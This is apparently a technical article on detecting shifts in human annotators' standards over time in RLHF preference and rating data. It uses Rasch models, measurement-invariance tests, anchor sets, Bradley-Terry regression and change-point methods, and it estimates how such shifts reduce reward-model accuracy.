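Other researchers use different limits for the fall in CFI. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* cites a stricter limit of 0.002, while *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allowed 0.02.

Whether a study accepts invariance can depend on the fit criterion it uses. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students’ perception, motivation, and performance* tested whether a questionnaire worked the same way for male and female students. At the scalar step, 15 new constraints raised the chi-square by 70.15, a highly significant increase. But CFI fell only from 0.976 to 0.966 and RMSEA rose only from 0.048 to 0.056, so the study accepted invariance. It would have rejected invariance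 under the stricter CFI limit.

Beribisky and Hancock recommend an index that would also have raised the alarm. The change in RMSEA can be small simply because the model is large, since the misfit from a few bad constraints is spread over all the degrees of freedom. Their preferred index, RMSEA_D, considers the new constraints alone:

RMSEA_D = √[ G × (Δχ² − Δdf) / (Δdf × (N − G)) ]

where Δχ² is the rise in chi-square, Δdf the number of new constraints, G the number of groups and N the sample size. For the students it comes to about 0.11, well above the usual limit for a reasonable fit. The index has critics too, and one of its creators later advised against it because it was so sensitive.

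*Construct validation of HER-WELL* notes that fixed cut-offs transfer poorly between models, especially for ratings in ordered categories. Developers can instead simulate data that resemble their own but contain no shift, and measure how much the fit changes by chance. Sample size matters whichever limit they choose. According to *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, in simulations with the 0.002 limit, samples of 400 could reliably reveal only large departures from invariance, while samples of 800 had adequate power.

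### An example with four criteria

In this example, which uses invented numbers, annotators rate responses from 1 to 7 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. The policy improves between the early and later periods, raising average quality from 0 to 0.5. The annotators also become stricter about accuracy, which lowers its intercept by one point. The loading of tone doubles.

| Criterion | Intercept, early → later | Loading, early → later | Average rating, early | Average rating, later | Later average under the early standard |
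|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.6 → 3.6 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Completeness | 4.4 → 4.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Clarity | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Tone | 5.0 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| All four | | | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

A developer who compared only the averages would conclude that the policy had barely improved, that accuracy had dropped by 0.6 points, and that tone had improved the most. Under the early standard, accuracy would have risen by 0.4 points, twice as much as tone.

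The metric test detects the change in tone's loading from the covariances between ratings. If quality has a variance of 1, the covariance between two criteria is the product of their loadings. When tone's loading rises from 0.4 to 0.8, its covariance with completeness rises from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The covariance between completeness and clarity stays at 0.36, so a wider spread of quality is unlikely to be the cause, because it would have raised every covariance. The scalar test then fails on accuracy, because the average accuracy rating fell while the averages for completeness and clarity rose.

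The developer can still compare the two periods by assuming partial invariance, which lets the parameters that changed differ between periods and holds the rest equal. Here, the loading of tone and the intercept of accuracy can differ, while completeness and clarity still link the two periods. Both rose by 0.3 points and both have a loading of 0.6, so quality rose by 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is the correct answer.

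This answer depends on which criteria the analyst believes stayed the same. The averages would be identical if quality had fallen by 0.75 and annotators had become more lenient about completeness, clarity and tone while judging accuracy as strictly as before. Analysts usually prefer the first explanation because it needs fewer changes, but the ratings alone can't prove it. Verdam and colleagues warn that two different adjustments can improve the fit equally, and that making one can make the other unnecessary. They advise repeating the search in different orders and considering what happened between the measurements. For example, a new instruction to check every factual claim would be a good reason to suspect that the standard for accuracy had changed.

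### The shift that passes every test

Annotators may also become stricter about everything at once. If this lowers each intercept by half its loading, average ratings change exactly as they would if quality fell by half a unit. A model with equal intercepts in both periods then fits perfectly, and the developer wrongly concludes that the responses got worse. These tests could miss a change like the general rise in severity on Chatbot Arena.

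A developer can also mistake a change in the policy for a change in the annotators. If the developer trains the policy to be warmer, its responses may earn higher marks for tone at the same general quality. The intercept for tone then rises, although no annotator has changed. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* similarly distinguishes a failure of invariance in patients' ratings from the response shift that may have caused it.

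An anchor set, a fixed set of prompts and responses that annotators judge again in each period, removes both problems. Because the responses stay the same, any systematic change in their ratings comes from the judging. In the example, the early responses would get an average of 3.6 for accuracy in the later period instead of 4.6, and the other averages would not change. Because each response appears twice, the analyst should let the errors in its ratings on the same criterion correlate across periods, as Verdam and colleagues do for patients.

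Health researchers use the then-test, in which patients at follow-up rate their earlier state again from memory. *Item response theory and factor analysis* applied it to 381 women with breast cancer and found a significant change in internal standards on 11 of 22 dimensions six months after surgery. The then-test is less reliable than having annotators rate saved responses again, because annotators can reread a response instead of relying on their memory of how good it was.

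The anchor set must contain responses of varied quality, because a loading describes how ratings differ between better and worse items. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea on several scales in two waves, typically about three weeks apart, without knowing that an idea would return. A single repeated idea is enough to detect a change in the average rating on each scale, but not a change in a loading.

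### Ratings in ordered categories

Annotators usually choose from a few categories, and the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. For such ratings, analysts assume that the annotator forms a continuous impression and converts it to a category using thresholds. For example, an annotator might give a 4 when the impression is between 0.8 and 1.6, and a 5 when it is above 1.6.

Thresholds then replace intercepts in the scalar test. If all the thresholds rise together, annotators have become stricter in general, whereas a rise in only the highest means they have become reluctant to give top marks. *Measurement invariance across age, gender, ethnicity, and psychopathology* applies the procedure to a questionnaire for children. It constrains loadings, thresholds and error variances, and compares the models with a version of the chi-square difference test for categorical data.

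### Separating annotators from responses

Factor analysis of this kind treats annotators as interchangeable. If stricter people join between the two periods, the intercepts can fall even though nobody has changed their standard.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how much a change of reviewers can affect average scores. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews, in 14 batches from March to August 2026. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second, who joined in late May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. The raw average stayed flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the first reviewer's own scores rose by 0.124 a month. A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the gap between the two reviewers was 1.40 standard deviations for response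 delays and only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation. The second reviewer, though stricter overall, was less likely than the first to report a critical failure.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, gives annotators a term of their own. For response n, criterion i and annotator j,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

where P_k is the probability of rating k and P_(k−1) the probability of the rating just below it. The left side is the log-odds of the higher rating. It rises with the quality of the response, θ. It falls with the difficulty of the criterion, δ, the severity of the annotator, α, and the threshold for that step on the scale, τ.

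Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3, the annotator has a severity of 0.2, and the threshold between "good" and "excellent" is 0.5. The log-odds of "excellent" over "good" are 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so "excellent" is 1.65 times as likely as "good". If the annotator's severity rises by 1, the log-odds fall to −0.5 and "excellent" is 0.61 times as likely as "good".

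The model can distinguish harsh annotators from poor responses only if annotators rate some of the same responses. If two groups have no responses in common, lower ratings from one group could mean that it is stricter or that it saw worse responses. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) recommends having several people, for example three to five, rate each response, with enough shared responses to link all the annotators.

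### Testing severity for drift

To test for drift, the analyst lets severity depend on the period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reviews three ways to do this:

- A separate term for each period, α_j + β_t, measures how much stricter the annotators became on average.
- A severity for each annotator in each period, α_jt, shows who changed.
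- A severity for each annotator, criterion and period, α_ijt, shows whether someone became stricter about accuracy but not tone.

If the version with period terms describes the data clearly better than the version without them, severity has drifted. The more detailed versions need more data because they estimate each severity from fewer ratings. Uto reduces this problem by assuming that an annotator's severity tends to be close to what it was in the previous period, which suits gradual change. Uto's model also has a parameter for how much each annotator's severity tends to change, so a developer can see whose ratings are unstable.

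Zhang and Esposito ran a simple check of the same kind, computing the gap between their two main reviewers in each of the nine batches that both had scored. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would explain, but it showed no trend. At least one reviewer therefore became somewhat stricter or more lenient relative to the other. The gap would not have changed if both had become stricter by the same amount, and Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they could not tell such a shift from a change in the AI system.

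The Rasch model also can't separate a change in annotator severity from a change in response quality when each response is rated in only one period. Adding 1 to all the later severities and 1 to the quality of all the later responses leaves every probability unchanged. Uto's model would still produce an estimate, because it assumes that everyone assessed comes from a single population. If the policy had improved between the periods, that estimate would tend to attribute the better ratings to more lenient annotators. Responses that annotators rate in both periods again provide the link needed to separate the two changes.

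The standard version gives every criterion the same loading, so it can't detect a change in weighting. Sawatzky and colleagues note that, within this family, only models with varying loadings can. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets loadings differ between both criteria and raters, and change smoothly over the sequence of ratings. This could reveal raters who distinguish less sharply between good and bad work as they tire. A separate term captures the influence of whatever the rater judged just before.

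### Hate speech, rated by people and by language models

The largest demonstration of the Rasch model on annotated text is *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, by Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues. In 2019 they collected ratings of 50,070 social media comments from 11,143 crowd workers. Workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanising, or whether it called for violence. The model combined the answers into one score that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

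Each worker rated 26 comments, six of them from a small reference set that the workers shared. These shared comments, along with overlaps among the rest, linked all the workers in one network. The resulting scores and the estimates of the workers' severity both had a reliability of 94%.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that annotators don't need to agree. A strict annotator and a lenient one should rate the same comment differently, and the model accounts for the difference as long as each is consistent. High agreement may only reflect a shared bias.

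Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the scale to examine nine language models as annotators. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the models' severity and thresholds. All nine models were more likely than the median person to call a comment hateful.

Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant, so the difference was not uniform. The language models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but tended to label comments dehumanising, violent or genocidal less readily. In the largest disagreements with people, the models' answers seemed to reflect a more literal reading of the severe questions. This looks like a difference in meaning, which a single figure for severity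 would have hidden.

The study also reversed the order of the questions, which made four of the models significantly stricter about what counted as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful category fell by almost half. Human annotators may react differently, but a developer who reorders an annotation form between periods should consider the new order as a possible cause of any shift in ratings.

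Agreement was again a poor guide to whether the rating scale worked. The models agreed fairly well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the thresholds for its five answers were out of order, so the answers did not work as five increasing steps. Merging some of the answers would be a reasonable fix. A developer should check that the thresholds are in order in each period before comparing them between periods.

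Neither study tested for change over time. Kennedy and colleagues gathered their ratings within six weeks, and Sachdeva and Boudol compared machines with people. But the same method can be used to test for it. A developer can estimate the quality of an anchor set and the difficulty of each criterion from the early ratings, hold those values fixed, and estimate annotators' severity from the later ratings. Terms for each combination of criterion and period then show which criteria's standards changed.

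### When the data are thin

These models need several criteria and many ratings, and preference datasets often lack both. This problem is most serious for factor analysis, which needs at least four criteria to test a model with one underlying quality in a single group. Ratings on four criteria have ten variances and covariances, and the model has eight parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom for testing it. With three criteria, there are six variances and covariances and six parameters, so the model fits the data exactly even if it is wrong.

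The Rasch model is less demanding. Uto's version works with one overall rating per response, provided that several annotators rate overlapping sets of responses in each period. It can detect a change in how severely annotators rate, but not whether they now care more about tone or mean something else by "helpful", because those questions concern how the criteria relate to each other.

Some developers have more than preference labels. The InstructGPT contractors, for instance, rated responses as well as ranking them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model to older ratings from OpenAI, in which 15 people scored summaries of 639 news articles on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. They concede that four criteria are few but note that a seven-point scale carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. Many summaries had only one rater, but the model still worked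 because enough others had more than one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a similar model separately to people's and language models' ratings of summaries.

Enough data to fit the model doesn't guarantee a trustworthy result. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark results often differ from the human test data that item response models were designed for. Annotation is closer to the original use because people do the rating, but many projects have few annotators and very uneven workloads. One safeguard is to simulate ratings using the project's pattern of who rated what, build in a known shift, and check whether the model detects it.

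A developer who has only preference labels can still ask annotators to rate a few hundred saved responses on four or five criteria. Those ratings would record the present standard, and the developer could compare them with ratings from later periods, but they can't show what annotators meant by "accurate" a year ago.

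## Testing pairwise labels for a change of standard

The tests for ratings rely on several scores for each response. A preference label is a single choice, so it provides no covariances for estimating loadings. It also has no intercept for severity, because a uniform change in severity cancels out of a comparison. Preference labels can still reveal changes in weighting and meaning, but the developer has to look for them by checking whether annotators who see the same two responses still choose the same one.

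Labels from two periods also usually compare different responses. If annotators choose the warmer response more often in September than in March, they may have come to value warmth more, or the policy's warm responses may have become more accurate. As with ratings, having annotators judge some of the March pairs again shows which explanation is right. This can be done without advance planning if the prompts and responses still exist.

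### Designing the anchor set

For preference labels, the anchor set consists of saved pairs. The developer stores each pair exactly as annotators saw it, formatting included, and mixes it into ordinary work without marking it.

The pairs should differ in the qualities whose weight might change, and in some of them two qualities should conflict, as with the accurate but curt response and the warmer one. Pairs in which either response is about equally likely to be chosen are the most sensitive to a change of standard. A shift that lowers the log-odds by 1 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but reduces 0.95 only to 0.87. A few pairs with one clearly better response are still useful, because choosing the worse one suggests inattention.

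Each annotator should see some pairs again within the same period and others again in the next period. Repeats within a period show how often people contradict themselves when their standard has had little time to change, which gives a baseline for the repeats between periods. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences, recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In its example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. It also recommends at least 15–20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to measure a modest shift in one person.

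The interface should randomise which response appears on the left. Otherwise a growing habit of choosing the left one would look like a change in preference. Swapping the sides on half of the repeated pairs reveals the habit, because annotators who have it will contradict themselves more often on the swapped pairs than on the unswapped ones.

Some annotators should work in both periods, alongside newcomers. If the annotators who stayed judge the anchor pairs differently in the second period, their standard has probably changed. If only the newcomers judge them differently, the change comes from recruitment.

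Each label needs to be recorded with its date, annotator, interface and guideline version. When the guidelines change, it helps to have the same annotators judge anchor pairs just before and just after. A sudden change in their judgments over those few days is much more likely to come from the new guidelines than from slow drift.

### Trend scoring in educational testing

Testing agencies have long had new raters re-score old answers, a practice called trend scoring. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) uses it to report how American students' performance changes over time. As NAEP described the process in 2009, current scorers mark a pool of responses from an earlier assessment, and the scoring system compares their scores with the original ones. To measure agreement within a year, a second scorer also marks 5% of current responses in large state samples and 25% in smaller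 national ones. Staff record every change to the scoring documents in each question's history, which they review before the next round.

NCES, the statistics agency responsible for the assessment, expects agreement across years to be close to the agreement raters reached earlier within a single year. Its standard varies by question. It expects raters to agree almost always on a simple two-point mathematics question, but accepts 60% exact agreement on a complex six-point writing task.

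However, agreement is a weak measure of change in close comparisons. If annotators in the earlier period prefer the accurate response with probability 0.62, two of their independent judgements agree 52.9% of the time. If the probability falls to 0.55 in the later period, an early and a late judgement agree 51.2% of the time. Agreement drops by less than 2 points even though the preference has moved by 7, so the developer should also look at the direction of the change.

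The choice of old answers can also make the standard appear to have changed when it hasn't. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example in which the same scoring behaviour looks stable, more lenient or stricter depending only on how many old answers with each score the agency selects. Some low scores are due to bad luck, so answers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time.

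The same thing happens with pairs. Suppose annotators have a 62% chance of preferring the accurate response in both periods, and the developer re-collects labels only for pairs in which the accurate response won the first time. Its share of wins falls from 100% to 62% even though the annotators' standard has not changed. Counting how often the "early winner" wins again has the same flaw. It is safer to select pairs without looking at their labels and to define the two sides by something fixed, such as which response is more accurate.

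When selection by label is unavoidable, Donoghue and Sgammato propose comparing the new scores with second scores from the original period. In the example, second judgements from the early period would also favour the accurate response 62% of the time. If later judgements of the selected pairs favour it 55% of the time, the shift is 7 percentage points, not 45.

This approach was tested in a large simulation that included answers scored in only two categories, the format closest to a preference label. The usual paired test raised far too many false alarms when the selection contained equal numbers of each score. The comparison with second scores kept false alarms at about 2% or less on average, whatever the selection, and detected large shifts well. Moderate shifts were harder to detect with only 50 answers. When the scoring of a question has changed badly, an agency may treat it as a different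 question in each period or drop it.

### Telling a shift from inconsistency

An annotator who sees a pair twice may choose differently without any change of standard. If the standard is stable and the developer ignored the original labels when choosing which pairs to repeat, switches from the accurate response to the warm one should be about as common as switches the other way. A change of standard adds switches mainly in one direction. If 20 of 100 repeated pairs get a different label, a split of 10 and 10 gives no sign of a change of standard, while a split of 17 and 3 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

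*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026) contains a small audit of this kind. Its annotators checked two batches for "annoying" phrases, and in each batch 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeated items the same label as the first time, and the other did so for 67.

Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which doesn't suggest a shift. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels nearly doubled between the batches. This annotator switched to "annoying" twice and never switched away from it.

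The repeats could not have detected that jump, because each item was repeated within its own batch and the jump happened between batches. Repeating first-batch items in the second batch would have tested for it directly. The jump may not be real, since the paper's test for a trend across this annotator's labels gives p = 0.07. If it is real, it may only be a change in severity, which would not necessarily affect comparisons.

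Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consistency:

- Temporal consistency means that an annotator judges the same item alike at different times.
- Framing consistency means that different wordings of the same question get the same answer.
- Order consistency means that swapping the responses does not change the choice.
- Cross-item consistency means that an annotator takes a coherent position on different items about the same value.

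The researchers applied the first two checks to public datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. When the researchers considered two prompts to be the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

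The frequency of such contradictions in PRISM is less clear. The main analysis counts a difference of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%), but a robustness check in the same paper gives 55% of 43,933 pairs.

The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Annotators counted as inconsistent if their ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with their ratings of randomly chosen prompts. By that measure, which uses no repeated items, someone who separates mild privacy risks from serious ones can look less consistent than someone who rates them all alike.

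The verdicts came from simulated panels of five annotators. Drawing all five from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The verdicts therefore depended on who was on the panel, but this doesn't show that filtering out less consistent annotators made them better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

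Filtering annotators can also change the standard. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the remaining group stricter. If a developer filters annotators in September but not in March, the labels could shift even though no individual annotator changed their standard.

Annotators can be perfectly consistent and still apply different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can repeat their judgements reliably. If one person moves from the first meaning to the second between periods, having that person label the same pairs in both periods can reveal the change. But if a newcomer has held the second meaning all along, their repeated labels will look perfectly consistent. The developer would need to compare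 the newcomer's choices on the anchor pairs with other people's, or ask the newcomer to explain them.

### Adding the period to the Bradley-Terry model

Repeats show that choices have changed, but not which quality now counts for more. A regression version of the Bradley-Terry model can show this. It replaces the difference between two scores with a weighted sum of the differences in measured features:

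P(left preferred) = sigmoid(c + β·d + T × γ·d)

Here d lists how much the left response exceeds the right one on each feature, such as accuracy, warmth and length. The weights in the early period are β. T is 0 for early labels and 1 for later ones, so γ is the change in each weight. The constant c captures a habit of choosing the left side, and it can also change over time.

The developer fits the model with and without γ and compares them:

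LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with γ − log-likelihood without γ)

If the weights haven't changed, this likelihood ratio follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each weight in γ. With two features, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. The individual values in γ indicate which quality gained or lost weight, which the overall test does not.

Tired annotators can also produce a significant result, because random choices pull every probability towards 0.5. The table compares this effect with a change of standard. The early weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.25 for warmth. In one later period, a change of standard raises the weight of warmth to 0.75, and in the other, noise halves both weights.

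| Left response compared with right | Early | Later, warmth counts more | Later, noisier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point more accurate, 2 points less warm | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 1 point more accurate, equally warm | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Equally accurate, 1 point warmer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

To tell a change in noise from a change in priorities, the developer can fit a third version of the model, in which a single factor multiplies all the early weights. If it fits about as well as the version with a free γ, annotators have become noisier or more decisive but kept the same priorities. If the version with a free γ fits clearly better, the balance between features has changed. This comparison needs at least two features. With only one kind of pair, a fall in the preference rate from 0.62 to 0.55 could have either cause, although noise alone would require 58% of choices to become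 random, which hidden repeats would reveal.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* uses a simpler regression of this kind to predict choices in four preference datasets from each response's length and whether it contains a phrase such as "rather than". A program can measure both features identically in every period. Qualities such as warmth need a rater, and if that rater's standard drifts, the drift will look like a change in the annotators' standard. The developer should score the warmth of responses from both periods at the same time, with the same rater or the same fixed language model.

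A missing feature can also make the annotators' standard seem to change. If the policy's warmer responses also become better organised, and the model has no feature for organisation, the weight of warmth will seem to rise. A change in the responses can't cause this on the anchor set, because those responses are fixed. The developer can also give each anchor pair its own baseline, as Chen and colleagues did for model pairs, so that the features only have to explain changes from that baseline.

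Even then, the weight on warmth may rise because annotators now value organisation and the warmer anchor responses are also better organised. Varying the features independently across the anchor set makes this less likely.

The chi-square threshold assumes independent labels, but labels from the same annotator or on the same pair are not independent. Resampling whole annotators and whole pairs gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. Checking that the basic model fits each period also helps, because if it doesn't, an apparent change in weights may only reflect a different mix of pairs. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether comparisons follow such a model.

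### Pairs that change on their own

Sometimes verdicts on a few pairs change even though the general weights stay the same. Exam designers use the term differential item functioning for a similar pattern, in which students of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For preference labels, the pair corresponds to the question and the period to the group. To test for this, the developer adds a term for one pair in the later period and checks whether it improves the model.

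Suppose annotators begin to count a missing caveat as an inaccuracy. Labels will shift only on pairs in which one response lacks a caveat, and an accuracy feature scored under the old definition won't explain the shift. Reading the flagged pairs side by side may reveal what they have in common. The test is therefore one of the few ways to find a change in meaning that the developer did not anticipate.

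The test needs about 64 judgements of each pair in each period to detect a fall from 0.62 to 0.38 with 80% power. A developer who tests 200 pairs at the 5% level should also expect about ten false alarms, and correcting for them requires even more judgements.

As with rating criteria, the developer can only detect a change in one pair by comparing it with pairs that stayed the same, and may not know which those are. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) addresses this problem for test questions. If most of the anchor pairs moved in the same direction, the test might flag the few that did not.

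### When the date of the change is unknown

The regression needs a date at which to divide the labels. A new guideline supplies one, but a gradual change in the team does not. Trying every possible date and keeping the most significant result produces false alarms, because each date is another opportunity to find a significant difference by chance.

Score-based tests avoid this by fitting one model to all the labels and examining its errors in time order. ("Score" here means the slope of the log-likelihood, not a reward.) For each label, the developer multiplies the prediction error by the difference in a feature between the two responses, and keeps a running total. If warmth gained weight in June, the single model overpredicts preference for warmth before June and underpredicts it afterwards, so the total falls until June and then climbs back to zero. The test checks whether the total's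 largest departure from zero is bigger than chance would produce. The point where that departure occurs suggests when the standard changed.

Bradley-Terry trees, which Strobl and colleagues introduced in 2011, build on this idea. The procedure runs the test along several variables, such as the date, the guideline version and the annotator's experience. It splits the labels where the weights are least stable, then repeats the search in each part. A tree might show that weights changed in June, but only for annotators with less than a month's experience.

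Other methods estimate the dates of several changes at once. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, look for dates at which the items' scores jump. Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, model an item's score as its own constant plus a weighted sum of its features. They fit separate constants and weights to each stretch of time and penalize every extra stretch. On basketball results, their method found dates that matched significant events in the league's history.

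The penalty is large when every item has its own constant. With 20 responses, three features and 2,000 judgements, the method accepts a single change halfway through only if it improves the log-likelihood by about 77. The method also needs enough comparisons of the same items in every stretch. Ordinary preference data rarely provide these, because most responses appear in only one or two pairs, but an anchor set can.

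These methods can date a change in standard only if annotators judge anchor pairs throughout the project, not just at the start and end. Both change-point methods assume sudden jumps, so a regression whose weights change a little each month is better suited to a steady drift like the one on Chatbot Arena.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall from 62% to 55% in how often annotators prefer the accurate response. The usual requirements are a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For independent judgements, the number needed in each period is

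n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.62 and p₂ = 0.55, the required sample size per group is 7.84 × 0.483 / 0.0049, or about 770 labels. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many.

Judgements are independent here if each one uses a different pair and a different annotator, which is rarely practical. Suppose that ten people judge each pair and that the true preference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the developer draws new pairs in the second period, some of the difference between periods will come from the change of pairs. The developer then needs about 2.5 times as many judgements, or roughly 1,900 per period.

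Using the same pairs in both periods removes that source of error and reduces the number of judgements needed to about 650, but this figure applies only to the change on those pairs. A change in weighting affects some pairs more than others, so a developer who wants to generalise to other pairs needs many pairs as well as many judgements. Sixty-five pairs with ten judgements each will usually be more informative than thirteen pairs with fifty each.

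Having the same annotator judge the same pairs in both periods does the most to reduce the number of pairs needed. If 20% of choices change, with 13.5% moving away from the accurate response and 6.5% towards it, about 320 repeated pairs are enough to reliably detect the net shift of 7 points. With 80 repeated pairs and the same rate of change, the net shift would have to be about 14 points.

That calculation assumes 320 independent repeats, which a few annotators can't supply. Comparing the two periods cancels out each annotator's stable habits but not changes in how that annotator judges. If two of ten annotators come to value warmth more and the rest stay the same, more repeats from these ten will measure the group's average change more precisely, but they won't show how common such a change is among the annotators the developer might hire next.

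## Whether gains made under early standards survive

When annotators' standards change, a reward model trained on their early labels may no longer predict which response they choose. Annotators may no longer prefer the policy trained on that reward model to the model it started from.

A reward model can mispredict many pairs of answers that are close in quality even though the policy it trained gives better answers by almost anyone's standard. It can also predict most pairs correctly and still push the policy towards a quality that annotators no longer value.

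### How many predictions a shift spoils

Suppose the reward model agrees with the early labels on a share a of held-out pairs, and annotators with the late standard would reverse a share f of those labels. Wherever a label flips, a right prediction becomes wrong and a wrong one becomes right. If flips are equally common among right and wrong predictions, then

late accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1)

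If a reward model starts with an accuracy of 0.75 and 10% of the labels then flip, it loses 7.5 points on labels it had predicted correctly and gains 2.5 on labels it had predicted incorrectly, so its accuracy falls to 0.70.

Flips may not fall so evenly. If c is the reward model's early accuracy on the flipped pairs alone, the exact result is

late accuracy = a − f(2c − 1)

Accuracy falls to a − f if the reward model was right about every flipped pair, and rises to a + f if it was wrong about all of them. In the example, accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85.

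When annotators change how they weigh their criteria, the first labels to flip tend to be those on pairs of nearly equal answers, where reward models are least accurate. For example, Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 was right about only 54.7% of the pairs in its annotators' weakest category of preference. If 10% of all labels flipped and every flip fell on pairs like these, accuracy would drop by less than one point. If the same number flipped because annotators abandoned a rule the model had learned well, such as a preference for longer answers, accuracy would drop by nearly 10 points. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the standard has barely changed.

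The formula with a applies only to labels that flip because the standard changed. Ordinary inconsistency also flips labels, but it doesn't lower accuracy further, because the early accuracy already reflects it. Suppose that on every pair, annotators choose the majority's preferred response 90% of the time. Two judgements of the same pair then differ 18% of the time. The formula would predict a fall from 0.75 to 0.66, but accuracy on the second set of labels would still be 0.75. Half of the flips would fall on the quarter of pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the first label, often because the first annotator had made a mistake.

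New annotators can disagree with old labels very often. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 crowd workers judged pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. They agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance. But researchers had agreed with the original annotators only about 63% of the time, so the passage of time probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

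A developer who has late labels for the anchor pairs can score the reward model on both the early and late labels of those pairs and compare the two accuracies, without estimating f. The pairs need to be kept out of the training data, because a reward model that had memorised their early labels would score too high on them, making the loss of accuracy look larger than it was.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward model accuracy fell 2.8 points, from 72.4% to 69.6%, on unfamiliar annotators. The formula gives the same drop if about 6% of labels flip independently of the model's errors. This is roughly the effect of using new people on the same project, and new guidelines could reduce accuracy by more or less.

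### Predicting later choices

The most direct evidence that a preference model can go out of date comes from a study of kidney allocation rather than chatbots. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the one available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

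Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the facts shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and participants who completed all five took about 201 hours (just over eight days). The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

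On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts conflicted. These percentages count every departure from a participant's more common answer, including those within a single session, so they combine ordinary inconsistency with any change in standards.

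Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in weighting by fitting a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. They then checked how often the models from two sessions chose the same patient in 10,000 random pairs. Agreement, corrected for chance, declined as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12).

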